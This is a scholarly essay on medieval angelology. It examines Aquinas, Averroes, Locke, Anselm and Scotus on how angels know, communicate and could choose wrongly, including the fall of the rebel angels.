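Avempace's argument concerns "quiddity", the scholastic term for what a thing is. The mind can abstract the quiddity of a dog from a dog. If this quiddity has a quiddity of its own, the mind can abstract that as well. This cannot go on forever, so it must end in a quiddity that has no further quiddity, which is what a separate substance is. On this view, someone who kept abstracting from material things such as dogs would eventually understand a separate substance such as an angel.

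Avempace's second argument started from the fact that two people who think of a horse each have their own likeness of it. If people could understand something without such a likeness, it would have to be one and the same thing in all their minds. Avempace thought that abstraction also leads to an object like this, and that it could only be a separate substance.

In the *Summa Theologiae*'s question on how the soul knows what is above it, Aquinas replies that the argument would succeed if Plato had been right. Plato believed that the forms of material things exist by themselves without matter, so stripping away the matter would lead us to them. But if angels are altogether different in nature from material things, we cannot reach knowledge of them by abstraction. In the *Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas adds that the quiddity of a material thing includes matter as well as form, as being a dog includes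 having flesh and bones, though not any particular flesh and bones.

This reply seems right. Leaving more and more out of the idea of a dog gives the idea of an animal, then of a living thing, then of a body. Each idea applies to more things than the last but includes less detail about them, and none describes a mind that knows without senses.

Taylor explains in *Averroes Epistemology and Its Critique by Aquinas* that Averroes held human thinking to depend on two intellects that are substances separate from individual people. One of them, the agent intellect, makes things understandable. Because it is a separate substance, it naturally understands other separate substances, so a person who could think entirely by means of it would understand them too.

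According to Aquinas, Averroes described this union as something that grows. The agent intellect and what a person already knows produce understanding together, as a workman and a saw cut wood. When people come to understand something, they receive the agent intellect with it, as the eye receives light with colour. The union becomes closer as they understand more, and it is complete when they understand everything that can be understood from material things. In a chapter of the *Contra Gentiles* reprinted in *Summary Against Modern Thought*, Aquinas reports that people can help one another towards this goal through the sciences, and that whoever reaches it is "like some sort of God".

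Aquinas gives six replies. He denies that the agent intellect is a separate substance. He takes it to be a power of each person's soul, limited in this life to what phantasms can supply. If it were separate, people could not understand by means of it, because every agent acts through a form of its own. They would also receive only its light and not its powers, just as someone who sees colours in sunlight does not gain the powers of the sun.

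In his next reply, Aquinas grants Averroes, for the sake of argument, a real union with the agent intellect. That union would be only as full as the knowledge that produced it, and understanding a separate substance is greater than understanding all material things together. Even complete knowledge of nature would therefore not amount to knowledge of an angel.

The last two replies are about happiness. On Averroes's theory hardly anyone could be happy, because hardly anyone could learn everything about material things, whereas Aristotle says happiness is open to everyone capable of virtue. Aristotle also says people attain the highest happiness through wisdom, which is a science, and does not mention union with an intellect. These replies would not trouble a philosopher who thought happiness was rare or that Aristotle was wrong.

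Taylor notes that scholars have often called Aquinas's critique devastating. The reply that grants the union is the most useful here because it does not depend on any theory of what the agent intellect is. Averroes needs knowledge of lower things to at some point become knowledge of higher ones, and he has not explained why it would.

Averroes also argued that if humans could not understand separate substances, nature would have made those substances understandable for nothing. Aquinas answers that separate substances understand themselves and one another, and that their purpose is not to be understood by humans. In his commentary on Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, he makes the same point by saying that the eagle can see the sun even though the owl cannot.

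### What the limit does to Aquinas's own theory

Aquinas distinguishes knowing *that* a thing exists from knowing *what* it is. He says in his *Commentary on Boethius's De Trinitate* that in this life the human mind cannot directly grasp what a separate substance is, because the mind depends on images as sight depends on colour. People can know about angels mostly by negation, denying of them what is found in material things, and by comparison, saying how angels relate to such things.

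Aquinas points out in the *Contra Gentiles* that negation can give real knowledge of God. Someone who knows enough about what God is not can tell God apart from everything else, but still does not know what God is. Aquinas thinks people can know slightly more about angels. An angel and a stone are both substances, so a few general notions apply to both, and these notions give people some positive knowledge of angels. The soul's knowledge of itself also gives it some idea of what an immaterial thing is like, but nobody in this life knows the specific nature of an angel.

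The body is not the only obstacle to human knowledge of angels. Aquinas thought that a soul after death would know other souls perfectly by its natural powers, but angels only imperfectly, because a lower mind does not fully understand a higher one even when both are free of matter.

Yet Aquinas wrote at length about how angels know, choose and are ranked. Much of this fits within his limits on what humans can know about them. He denies that angels have matter, senses or a need to reason, and he compares them with one another when he says that higher angels know through fewer likenesses than lower ones.

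Aquinas goes further when he claims that angels have likenesses from God, because he is then describing how their knowledge works. He reaches this claim by elimination, starting from principles he takes to hold for every mind, such as that knowing a thing requires a likeness of it. This is a legitimate way to learn about something unfamiliar. A physicist blind from birth can work out that sight depends on light and fails in fog, without knowing what red looks like. In the same way, Aquinas could show that an angel must have a certain kind of likeness without knowing what it is like to think with one.

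The physicist, however, can check her conclusions with people who see. Aquinas has only his principles, and he learned what knowledge is from the human case. If angels do what humans do, only better, we can reasonably expect the same principles to hold for them. But if, as Cory puts it, their knowing differs from human knowing as much as thinking differs from hearing, this expectation needs a separate defence. A detailed theory of angels becomes harder to trust as the supposed difference from humans grows. Cory concedes that exemplar universals are hard to describe because humans have no experience of them, and she offers her account of what an angel's experience is like as speculation.

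Aquinas could use the same limit to defend his claim that a likeness without parts can contain every dog in detail, by saying that no human should expect to understand how it does. But Henry of Ghent could say the same about his single habit, and Scotus about how a body helps to cause a thought in an angel. Because the defense works equally well for every theory, it gives no reason to prefer Aquinas's.

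Aquinas seems to have known how little he could claim about the difference between angels and souls. He listed five proposed differences and said there were so many because the essential differences between things are unknown and have no names, so people identify them by their effects, as they use heat and cold to tell fire from water.

### Locke's guesses about spirits

The English philosopher John Locke took up the subject in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He rejected the scholastic theory of likenesses and held that all human ideas come either from the senses or from the mind's awareness of its own activity. People form their idea of a higher spirit, he argued, by taking what they find in themselves, such as knowledge and power, and supposing more of it.

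Locke still thought it probable that there are more kinds of intelligent being above humans than kinds of material thing below them. He saw no gaps in nature from humans downwards. Some fish have wings, some birds live on the water, seals belong to both land and sea, and the lowest animals hardly differ from the highest plants. He reasoned that it would suit God's wisdom and goodness for creatures to rise above humans by equally small steps. He also argued that humans are much further from God than from the lowest thing that exists, which leaves room for more kinds above than below.

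Locke's argument for kinds of beings above humans is weaker than it looks. He had some evidence for the steps below humans, although it included reports of mermaids, but he had none for the steps above and relied only on his view of what God would do to extend the scale upward. He also admitted that people have no clear and distinct ideas of these higher kinds. They can suppose that the kinds differ from one another as much as animals do, but they cannot say how.

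In another chapter he offers what he calls an "extravagant conjecture" about how such beings might surpass humans. Perhaps spirits can take on bodies and reshape their sense organs to suit whatever they want to examine. A man who could reshape only his eyes this way could watch the particles moving in an animal's blood, and then see the whole animal.

Locke's spirits are almost the opposite of Aquinas's angels, because their advantage is better senses. He knew this guess was limited. He wrote that God could make creatures with a thousand ways of perceiving that humans lack, but that humans cannot guess what those ways are, because even their guesses use ideas from their own experience. He doubted that anyone could imagine angels' knowledge except on a human model.

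Locke also saw that a large enough difference of degree could separate minds almost as completely as a difference in kind. Just before his guess about spirits, he imagines a man whose sight is a thousand times sharper than the best microscope. This man might see the particles in a clock's spring yet be unable to take in the hands and the dial together, so he could not tell the time. Locke doubts that the man could even discuss colours with other people, since nothing would look the same to him as to them.

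## What an angel cannot know, and how angels communicate

Aquinas held that no angel can naturally know future events that present causes leave open, the private thoughts and choices of other minds, or what God has freely decided to do. A more intelligent angel would face the same limits, because angels know things through likenesses of the things' natures, and these matters depend on something other than those natures.

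### Events that have not happened yet

According to Aquinas, a future event can be known in its causes or in itself. Some causes always produce their effects, so anyone who understands them can be certain of those effects, such as tomorrow's sunrise. Other causes usually produce their effects, so a doctor can expect a patient to recover but can't be certain. Angels make better forecasts than humans because they understand the causes more deeply, just as good doctors make better forecasts than poor ones. But Aquinas says that chance events, which rarely follow from their causes, are completely unknown in advance.

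Only God can know a future event in itself, because that would mean seeing it happen. In *On Evil*, a set of disputed questions, Aquinas compares God to someone on a height who sees everyone on the road below at once. A traveller on the road sees only the people ahead or close by. One objection is that angels are above time too. Aquinas replies that they are above the time that the heavens measure, but their thoughts still come one after another, so they have a before and after of their own.

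Another objection starts from Aquinas's own theory. An angel has had its likeness of dogs since it was created, so it should have known about Fido centuries before Fido was born. Aquinas answers that a dog has no nature until it exists, so before then it cannot resemble anything, including the angel's likeness. Distance is not an obstacle, because a dog on the other side of the world already exists.

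Aquinas concludes that a forecast is not strictly knowledge of the future, because knowing an event in its cause means knowing how that cause is now inclined to act. A doctor who correctly predicts that a patient will recover knows something about the patient's present condition. An angel has the same kind of knowledge, but more of it.

In *On Evil* Aquinas also considers an argument that everything happens by necessity. If a man eats salty food he will be thirsty, if he is thirsty he will go out at night, and if he goes out he will be killed, so once he has eaten, his death is necessary. Following Aristotle, Aquinas rejects the argument's two assumptions. One is that a sufficient cause always produces its effect, but water can stop a fire from burning wood. The other is that everything has a cause. If a man digs a grave where someone else has buried treasure, the digging and the burying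 each have a cause, but Aquinas says that their coincidence has none.

The last point doesn't rule out an angel foreseeing the discovery. If the angel knew where the treasure was and that the man was going to dig there, it would know that he was going to find it, whether or not the coincidence had a cause of its own. Aquinas seems to allow for this in *Question Eight*. He says that an event can be uncertain given one cause but necessary given several together, and that angels therefore know as necessary some events that look uncertain to us. For purely natural events, then, a mind that knew more causes would foresee more. Knowing more causes would not help with the gravedigger if he is still free to dig elsewhere, because then no collection of present causes settles what he will do.

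Guardian angels can do their work without such knowledge. Aquinas says that someone who looks after others needs only to foresee what might happen and take precautions.

### Thoughts and choices

A thought that someone is having now already exists, so Aquinas needs another reason why an angel cannot see it. People have many more likenesses in their minds than they use at any one time, and they choose which to use. Aquinas says that one angel can see the likenesses in another's mind without knowing which of them the other is considering. Similarly, a visitor can see every book on a friend's shelves without knowing which one the friend is thinking about. Even an angel that knew which likeness a person was using would not know the thought, because a person can think many things about dogs through one likeness of dog.

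How a mind uses its likenesses depends on its will, and Aquinas holds that only God can act on a will from within. In *Question Eight* he adds that angels know by likenesses of things in nature, but the movement of a will does not depend on any natural cause.

An angel can know all of an animal's desires and mental images, because they follow from bodily causes. It can also know human desires and images insofar as they have bodily causes, but not necessarily when the person's reason and will direct them. For example, two people might picture the same house, one because she wants to buy it and the other because she grew up there.

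Howard Kainz objects that minds without matter should be completely transparent to one another. Aquinas says that an angel is transparent to itself because it has no matter, and no matter separates it from other angels either. Anything in an angel's nature that hid it from others, as a body would, should also hide it from itself. Casey replies that a human being has two sources of privacy, the body and the will, and that an angel has only the will. The likenesses that angels have of each other reveal their natures but not their free acts. Casey explains that the will would not be free if natural causes governed it.

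This reply explains why an angel cannot predict a free choice, but not why it cannot see one already made. An event can be free or accidental and still be plain to see once it happens, as when a person freely stands up. Aquinas also needs to claim that an angel's likenesses do not represent acts of will. He argues for this by saying that a rational creature is subject to God alone. That might show that no angel can move another's will, but an angel might still see a will that it cannot move.

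Angels can still make inferences, or at least do what would be inference in a human being. Aquinas notes that a change of expression can reveal a thought and that doctors can detect some emotions from the pulse. Angels and demons can detect much slighter changes in the body. Augustine had written that demons sometimes learn people's thoughts from such signs with great ease, though he later said that nobody could be sure how they do it. O'Neill (2011), in *'You have been in Afghanistan, I perceive'*, explains that Augustine's demons have neither supernatural powers nor perfect knowledge. Their feats depend on natural abilities and long lives, and people marvel at them only as they marvel at a conjuring trick they don't yet understand. O'Neill's title quotes Sherlock Holmes, who infers this from Dr Watson's appearance alone when they first meet.

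Bodily signs give only general information. *Question Eight* points out that many different thoughts can make a person equally happy or sad. Thinking that has no bearing on action may not stir the body at all, since it is like looking at things in a picture. Someone proving a theorem about triangles would therefore be harder for an angel to read than someone planning a robbery.

### What God has freely decided

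The remaining limit concerns what Aquinas calls the mysteries of grace, the things God does for human salvation beyond the ordinary course of nature. The chief example is the Incarnation, in which Christians believe God became human. In the *Summa* article *Whether the angels know the mysteries of grace?*, Aquinas argues that these mysteries depend purely on God's will. An angel cannot learn another angel's thoughts when they depend on that angel's will, so it is even less able to learn what depends entirely on God's.

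Given Aquinas's premises, this is the clearest of the three limits. If God was free not to become human, then even an angel who fully understood human nature could not infer from it that God would do so.

Angels in heaven see God but do not fully comprehend him, so they learn only what he chooses to reveal. Aquinas thinks all of them knew about the Incarnation in general from the beginning of their happiness, because their work served it, but even the highest angels learned some of the details later. He cites Dionysius, who read the question "Who is he who cometh up from Edom?" in Isaiah as angels questioning Christ. God can also reveal future events and the secrets of hearts to angels.

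### An angel watches someone decide

Suppose Agnes, a merchant in Paris, is sitting up one night wondering whether to leave in the morning for Orléans, where her brother is ill. An angel is watching her.

The angel knows her, the road, and her brother's illness better than any human observer could. It knows that the sun will rise tomorrow. It cannot be as certain about the weather or her brother's health, but it can forecast the weather better than a sailor and his health better than a physician.

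The angel can also make a good guess about the journey, because Agnes is affectionate and stubborn and has gone to her brother every other time he was ill. Her heart is beating faster than usual, so the angel knows that something has stirred her, though it could be worry about her brother or fear of robbers on the road. The angel may also see an image of the Orléans gate in her imagination, but she could be picturing it because she means to go or because she is sorry that she can't.

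If Agnes silently decides at midnight to go to her brother, the angel doesn't know this directly. When she starts packing at one o'clock, it has strong evidence of her decision. When she leaves at dawn, it knows that she is on the road, since this is a present fact about a body. It still doesn't know for certain whether she went out of love for her brother or to be there when he makes his will.

An angel with a finer sense of heartbeats and a longer memory of Agnes's habits would guess better at every stage, and might be right about her almost every time. On Aquinas's view, it would still know only which way she was inclined, and she could go against that inclination until she chose. No angel could tell from the brother's illness whether God would cure him by a miracle, either.

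### How an angel can be wrong

An angel that lacks knowledge need not have false beliefs. Aquinas holds that no intellect is wrong when it simply grasps what a thing is, as sight is not wrong about colour. Humans make mistakes about natures because they put definitions together from parts. They may apply the definition of one thing to another, or combine parts that do not belong together. Aquinas's example is "a four-footed flying beast", since he thought there was no such animal. An angel doesn't put definitions together, so it either grasps a simple nature or misses it altogether, and cannot be mistaken about it.

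From a thing's nature, an angel can know what belongs to it naturally, but not what God may do with it beyond nature. A good angel therefore makes no judgement without deferring to God. A demon, whose will has turned away from God, sometimes judges by nature alone. Seeing a dead man, it may conclude that he will not rise again, and seeing Christ, it may conclude that he is not God. It is right about what corpses and human bodies can do by themselves, but it wrongly assumes that nothing else can happen.

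This explanation is hard to reconcile with Aquinas's claim that angels never join a subject to a predicate to know something. "This man will not rise" seems to be just such a judgement. Aquinas concedes that an angel's understanding can be false "accidentally", when it is wrongly referred to some joining or separating of concepts. A demon can therefore do something very like human judging, at least when it goes beyond what it naturally knows.

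Demons also make false predictions. Aquinas says that some are lies and others are mistakes, which happen when God stops the demons from doing what they had planned or acts outside the usual course of nature. When they predict correctly, they may have learned of the event from good angels, seen it in its causes, or announced what they were about to do themselves.

Aquinas does not mention there the most obvious way a forecast can fail, which is that a person might choose to do something unexpected. Garrigou-Lagrange does, in *Chapter 23* of his survey of Thomist thought, where he says that an angel can deceive itself when it forecasts free human acts or tries to read hearts. A careful angel can avoid this error. If it believes only that Agnes is inclined to go to Orléans, and she stays at home, its belief was still true. It would be mistaken only if it had taken her inclination to mean that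 she would certainly go.

### Speaking without a voice

Since angels cannot see each other's thoughts, they have to communicate them. In *The Speech Of The Angels*, a question of the *Summa*, Aquinas explains how by distinguishing three ways in which a thing can be present to a mind. A person may have knowledge stored away, be actually thinking of it, or direct the thought towards something else, such as an action or another person. The will moves the thought from each stage to the next. An angel speaks to another only by willing that the other know its thought, and the other then knows it.

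For humans, the body is another barrier, so someone who wants to share a thought has to put it into sounds or gestures that others can perceive. Aquinas quotes Pope Gregory the Great, who wrote that people stand behind "the wall of the body" and go out by "the door of the tongue". Angels have no bodies, so the "tongues of angels" in St Paul's letter are a metaphor for their power to make their thoughts known.

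Distance makes no difference to this kind of speech, because it is an act of intellect, so Aquinas takes the cry of Isaiah's Seraphim to one another to express the greatness of what they say. An angel can also speak to one angel without letting the others know what it is saying, since it discloses its thought by an act of will and chooses who receives it. Angels speak to God as well, to ask him what they should do and to express their wonder at him, but not to inform him.

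What happens in the angel who listens is harder to explain. According to *Question Nine* of *On Truth*, nothing passes from speaker to hearer. The hearer understands through a likeness of the speaker that it has had since its creation, and the relevant change is in the speaker, who has directed a thought towards the hearer. This raises the same problem as Fido's birth, because the hearer now knows something new although the speaker has done nothing to it. Aquinas accepts that the hearer goes from potentially knowing to actually knowing, but he attributes this to the change in the speaker and does not explain how that change can be enough.

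Giles of Rome, an Augustinian friar who studied in Paris in Aquinas's time, gave signs a larger role. In his theory, an angel that wants to communicate forms a sign of its thought, which another angel can understand. The sign is purely intelligible, with no sound or gesture, but it is distinct from the thought it expresses.

Aquinas considered whether angels need signs. In *Question Nine* he says that a sign in the strict sense is something from which a person reasons to something else, as a doctor judges health from the pulse. Angels do not reason, so they have no signs in this sense. He allows that an angel's likeness of a thing can loosely be called a sign, because it leads to knowledge of that thing. In the *Summa* he treats outward signs as something humans need because they have bodies. Goris (2003), in *The Angelic Doctor and Angelic Speech*, traces how Aquinas's thought on the subject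 developed.

Giles's proposal gives the hearer something definite to understand while keeping the thought itself private. It also explains how one demon could lie to another, by forming a sign of a thought it did not have. But it still needs Aquinas's appeal to the will. If the sign is in the speaker's mind, something must prevent angels other than the hearer from reading it. Giles could say that the speaker wills the sign to be available only to the hearer, but then Aquinas can ask why the speaker could not do the same with the thought itself.

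### How a higher angel teaches a lower one

Not all angelic speech improves the hearer's understanding. *Question Nine* gives two reasons why a mind may fail to know something. The thing may be out of its reach, like an unreported event in a distant place. Or the mind may already have what it needs but be too weak to see what follows, like a student who knows the principles of geometry but not the theorems. Speech provides knowledge that was out of reach, while what Aquinas calls illumination strengthens the mind so that it can see what follows from what it already has.

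In the *Summa*, Aquinas distinguishes speech from illumination by subject matter. If one angel tells another "I wish to learn this", it is only speaking, because he does not think that learning what someone else happens to want makes a mind more perfect. If it communicates a truth that has its source in God, it also illuminates. Lower angels can therefore tell higher ones what they think and want, but they never illuminate them. God's speech to angels always illuminates, because what he wills is a standard of truth.

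*How One Creature Moves Another*, also in the *Summa*, describes two parts of illumination. First, the higher angel turns to the lower one and strengthens its power to understand, as a hot body heats a cooler one nearby. Second, because the higher angel understands a truth through a conception too general for the lower angel to take in, it divides that conception into parts, as a good teacher breaks up a subject for a pupil.

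Suppose God reveals to a high angel that he will cure all the sick in Orléans, including Agnes's brother. The high angel understands every cure in a single thought. The brother's guardian angel could not follow that thought, so the high angel forms narrower ones, and the guardian learns from one of them that the brother will recover.

The subject has to be of this kind, since angels already have all their natural knowledge. Aquinas adds that the lower angel comes to see more through the likenesses it has, without receiving new ones.

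According to Aquinas, higher angels teach lower angels everything they know, because goodness by nature shares itself. The higher angels still understand it better, as a master understands a lesson better than the pupil he teaches. God also keeps revealing new things to the highest angels until the Last Judgement, so they always have something to pass on.

According to Aquinas, a lower angel never teaches a higher one. He admits that this kind of teaching sometimes happens in the Church, where a person of low rank may be holier or more learned than a superior. It cannot happen among angels, because their rank follows their closeness to God and clarity of knowledge. He considers the objection that God sometimes overrides the order of nature by working miracles, and might do the same with the order of angels. He replies that God works miracles in the physical world to lead people to know him,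 and a miracle among the angels could not serve that purpose because nobody on earth would see it. This gives a reason why God might choose not to instruct a lower angel first, but it does not show that he could not.

Illumination also acts only on the intellect. A higher angel can try to persuade a lower one by showing it that something is good, but only God, who gave the lower angel its will, can change that will from within.

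## How a mind without ignorance or passion could choose wrongly

According to Christian tradition, some angels freely turned against God. The Bible says little about this, and most medieval theologians took the story from Peter Lombard's *Sentences*. Tobias Hoffmann summarises it in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy* (2021). God created all the angels good, and they all stayed good for at least a short time. They were not unhappy, but they did not yet see God. With their first free decision, some chose to love God, who then made them unable to sin. Others sinned by pride and envy and fell from heaven. Lucifer, the highest angel, sinned first, and the other fallen angels consented to his sin. All of them became demons and could never again have a good will.

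Theologians accepted on authority that angels had sinned, but they still had to show that it was possible. This became difficult once they adopted Aristotle's account of action, which Latin writers began to use in the 1220s. Aristotle held that everyone who does wrong is in some way ignorant of the good. People can act against their better judgement, but only because a passion such as anger interferes with their thinking. Bad habits can also distort their view of what is worth having. Applied to angels, this leads to three claims that cannot all be true:

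1. Anyone who chooses wrongly does so because of ignorance, error, passion or bad habit.
2. Before they sinned, the angels had no passions, errors or bad habits, and no ignorance that could mislead them.
3. Some angels chose wrongly.

No theologian could deny that some angels had sinned. Theologians could hardly say that these angels were defective from the start, since God had made them and would be to blame for the defect. The debate was therefore mostly about whether to amend or abandon the claim that wrong choice requires ignorance or passion. Aristotle would have thought the case absurd, because he believed that separate substances never change.

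Hoffmann explains that the angels' fall became a test case for theories of free will. A human who does wrong may be tired, angry or badly brought up, but an angel's first choice depends only on what it thinks and wills.

### Why every intellect has a will

Aquinas starts from the idea that everything tends towards some good. He explains in *The will of the angels*, Question 59 of the first part of his *Summa theologiae*, that how a thing does this depends on what it knows. Plants and stones know nothing and follow their natures. An animal senses a particular good thing, such as sweet food, and wants it. A being with an intellect understands what goodness is, so it can want anything it sees as good. Aquinas calls this inclination to good in general "will", and concludes that angels have wills because they have intellects.

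Angels have free choice because they understand goodness in general, so they can judge for themselves whether a particular thing is good. A sheep that runs from a wolf has judged the wolf to be dangerous, but nature gave it that judgement and it cannot form a different one. An angel chooses without deliberating, since it does not reason.

Since the will follows the intellect, nobody can will something without seeing some good in it. Hoffmann and Michon (2017), in *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism*, illustrate this with drinking. A person who cannot tolerate gluten may crave a beer but will to avoid it. An alcoholic may will to drink too much, but only because he regards it as good. Happiness looks good from every point of view, so no one can help wanting it. Most other things look good in one way and deficient in another, and people are free to choose them or not.

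This theory leaves Aquinas few ways to explain the angels' fall. He holds that angels have no passions, because passions belong to the part of the soul that works through the body. When he attributes love or joy to angels, he means simple acts of will. He also denies that any angel was bad by nature. In the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, he argues that a mind could have a naturally bad will only if it naturally misjudged what is good. He thinks this is impossible because false judgements, like monstrous births, go against nature.

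### Wanting a good thing in the wrong way

Aquinas gives his solution in *The malice of the angels with regard to sin*, Question 63 of the same part of the *Summa*. He first argues that any creature can sin, because only God's will is its own rule, and a creature's will is right only when it conforms to God's. Similarly, an engraver can engrave badly because the rule for correct engraving is something other than his hand. If his hand were the rule, he could never make a mistake.

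People can choose wrongly by choosing something bad in itself, such as adultery. Aquinas thinks this always involves a mistake. The adulterer may know that adultery is wrong in general, but passion or habit makes this particular act look like a good thing to do now. People can also choose something good in the wrong way, as when someone prays without regard for the order the Church has laid down. Prayer itself is good, so the fault lies entirely in the choice. Aquinas says that this kind of sin, which is how the angels sinned, does not require ignorance, but only a failure to consider something that one ought to consider.

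Aquinas then has to say what good thing the fallen angels wanted. Theologians applied to Lucifer a verse in Isaiah, "I will be like the Most High", and many took it to mean that he wanted to be God's equal. Aquinas denies this in Question 63 of the *Summa Theologiae* and again, a few years later, in *On Evil*. An angel knows that it receives its existence from something higher, so it knows that it can't be God's equal, and nobody tries to get what he knows to be impossible. To become God's equal, an angel would also have to become a different kind of thing, and so cease to be itself. Aquinas says that a donkey does not want to be a horse, because the donkey would no longer exist. People overlook this because they think of a man rising in rank, which doesn't require him to become a different kind of thing.

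In *On Evil*, Aquinas concludes that the devil wanted the highest happiness, that of seeing God, but wanted to reach it by his own natural power and not through God's grace. He wanted to need no help from God beyond being kept in existence. It is as if a daughter wanted something good that her father already meant to give her, a house on her wedding day, but moved in a week early so as not to owe it to him.

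The comparison fails in one respect, because the daughter can move in early, whereas no creature can see God by its natural power. The devil's aim was therefore as impossible as equality with God, and Aquinas has argued that nobody pursues what he knows to be impossible. The *Summa* suggests a way out, because it describes the sin in two ways. The devil may have made the happiness that his own nature could reach his final goal, or he may have wanted to see God by his own power. Aquinas says that these views more or less coincide, since on both the devil looks to himself for his final happiness. But only the first aim was possible. In *On Evil*, Aquinas chooses the second version and allows that angels could lack knowledge about grace. If the devil didn't know that he needed grace, his aim makes sense, but then he sinned partly through ignorance and is harder to blame.

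According to Aquinas, an angel's first sin could only be pride. Greed for money, gluttony and lust need a body, and a mind that wants a spiritual good can go wrong only by refusing a superior's rule about it. Envy followed, because an angel that wants to be uniquely excellent will resent excellence in anyone else.

Greater intelligence did not protect angels from sin. Aquinas thinks it more probable that the chief rebel was the highest angel of all, since the motive for pride is one's own excellence and that angel had the most. He also considers John of Damascus's view that the rebel belonged to a lower rank, which would make sense if higher angels are less prone to sin. Other angels followed the chief rebel at the same instant, because angelic speech takes no time. They preferred serving a fellow creature to serving God because they hoped to reach happiness by their own natural powers under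 his leadership. Aquinas still thinks that most angels stayed loyal, since sin goes against an angel's natural inclination and what is unnatural happens less often.

### Whether the failure to consider has a cause

If the devil sinned because he did not consider God's rule, why did he not consider it? In the first question of *On Evil*, Aquinas discusses a carpenter who cuts a piece of wood crookedly because he has not used his ruler. The carpenter is not at fault merely for not using it, since nobody has to hold a ruler all day. He is at fault once he starts to cut without it. Similarly, nobody is able, or obliged, to think about God's law all the time. Not thinking about it is a mere absence, and it becomes a fault only when someone chooses without it.

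Aquinas says we need not look for a cause of this failure to consider, because the will's freedom to act or not to act is enough to explain it. He has good reason to stop there, since he needs the failure to come before the sin without being bad itself. If it were already a sin, there would have been a sin before the first sin, and if it were a defect in the angel's nature, God would be its cause.

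It is doubtful whether the carpenter example shows how inattention alone could be culpable. If the carpenter realises as he begins to cut that he ought to be using his ruler, he is knowingly cutting badly, and the problem is not inattention. If he does not realise it, he seems to have made an innocent slip. A human carpenter might be careless because he is tired or in a hurry, but an angel is never tired or hurried.

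Aquinas can reply that the carpenter was free to pick up the ruler. An angel is likewise free to consider God's rule, because its will determines what it thinks about. This freedom makes the angel responsible for failing to consider the rule, but it does not explain why one angel considered it while another, equally free, did not.

Hoffmann accepts in *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism* (2007) that all the angels acted for reasons, but that nothing fully explains why some acted for an adequate reason and others for an inadequate one. He takes this as evidence that Aquinas was not a determinist. Many readers, from Aquinas's first critics to some recent scholars, have suspected that he was. If people's judgements cause their choices, and they do not control their judgements, they do not control their choices either.

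Hoffmann and Michon answer that, for Aquinas, a reason for doing something need not be a reason for doing it *rather than* something else. Agnes's love for her brother explains why she travels to Orléans, but if she had stayed in Paris, her fear of robbers would have explained that equally well. Neither reason determines which she will do. They add that a person can always revise practical reasoning by changing or adding a premise. An angel doesn't reason in steps, so this point doesn't apply to it directly. But it too could see a reason for each course, since its own happiness was a reason to seize what it wanted and God's order was a reason to wait.

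This removes the inconsistency, because an angel can choose wrongly without ignorance or passion, and without wanting anything it sees as simply bad. But the failure to consider explains little, because it is as unexplained as the bad choice it was supposed to account for. And if the will decides what the intellect attends to, Aquinas has moved somewhat closer to the opponents who thought freedom belongs mainly to the will.

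### Anselm's two inclinations

Anselm, an archbishop of Canterbury who died in 1109, discussed the same event before Latin theologians knew Aristotle's ethics. In his dialogue *On the Fall of the Devil*, a student asks a teacher how an angel that had received everything from God could have gone wrong. The teacher looks for the answer in the will, not the intellect.

Anselm distinguishes two inclinations in an angel's will. One is towards advantage, the things that are good for the angel itself and make up its happiness. The other is towards justice, which he defines as rightness of will kept for its own sake. A just person wants what she ought to want because she ought to want it.

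The teacher asks the student to imagine God making an angel in stages. If God first gives it only the inclination to happiness, it will want as much happiness as it can conceive of, even to be like God. It deserves no blame for this, because it cannot want anything else. If God instead gives it only the inclination to justice, it will want only what is right, but it will deserve no praise, because it has no alternative. An angel can be just or unjust only if it has both inclinations and can keep its desire for happiness within the limits of what is right.

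In Anselm's dialogue, the devil wanted some advantage that he did not have and should not yet have wanted. The teacher admits he doesn't know what it was. The good angels gave it up for the sake of justice and later received it, while the bad angels gave up justice to get it and lost both. When the student asks why the devil willed as he did, the teacher answers that he did so only because he willed to, and that no other cause pushed or attracted him.

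Aquinas quotes Anselm with approval on what the devil wanted, but the two explain differently how he could want it. For Aquinas, an angel has one basic inclination, to the good, and goes wrong by overlooking something. Anselm gives the angel two inclinations that can conflict, and the angel can follow either, so it can choose wrongly without overlooking anything.

Anselm leaves one gap in the devil's knowledge. The devil knew he would deserve punishment, but not that God would punish him. Had he been certain, Anselm thinks, he could not have freely chosen what would make him miserable. This ignorance removed a deterrent but did not give him a reason to sin.

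Scholars disagree about how independent the two inclinations are. Hoffmann writes that, for Anselm, one can act on the will for happiness against the will for justice but cannot "bypass" the will for happiness. Jeffrey Hause, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, worries that readers will take this to mean that no one can choose justice at the expense of advantage, as Anselm's good angels did. The angels had to be just to become happy, but it doesn't follow that they were willing happiness when they willed justice. If they had chosen justice only as a route to happiness, they would not have kept it for its own sake, as Anselm's definition of justice requires.

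### Intellectualists, voluntarists and Scotus

Historians call thinkers who explain freedom mainly by the intellect "intellectualists", and those who explain it mainly by the will "voluntarists". For an article by the Catholic University of America, Hoffmann explained in everyday terms that intellectualists thought we choose badly because we don't know better, while voluntarists thought we do so because we have an evil will. He notes in his book that, strictly speaking, both sides believed it is the person who understands and chooses, by means of intellect and will, though they often wrote as if the two powers did these things on their own.

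Hoffmann counts Aquinas among the intellectualists, along with his contemporary Siger of Brabant, a Paris philosopher, and Godfrey of Fontaines, who taught theology there a little later. Durandus of Saint-Pourçain belongs with them in the next generation. Henry of Ghent and most of the Franciscans objected that people don't control what seems to them worth choosing, so a will that had to follow appearances would not be free. They also thought that tracing sin to faulty thinking made wickedness a kind of miscalculation. The bishop of Paris deepened the division in 1277 by condemning several intellectualist theses. Giles of Rome and later Peter Auriol looked for a position in between.

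According to Hause, each camp had a lasting problem. Voluntarists had to explain how a will can move itself, and intellectualists had to explain why natural causes do not determine the intellect's judgments, and with them the will.

Duns Scotus, the most influential of the voluntarists, bases his theory of freedom on Anselm's two inclinations, to advantage and to justice. He also imagines an angel with an inclination only to advantage. Its intellect would show it what was advantageous, and it would want this as strongly as it could, but it would not be free. The inclination to justice makes an angel free because it allows the will to restrain its desire for its own good. Scotus thinks the devil sinned by failing to exercise this restraint. The devil first loved himself too much, and then wanted happiness for himself without moderation. He may have wanted it more for his own sake than for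 God's, sooner than God intended, or without earning it.

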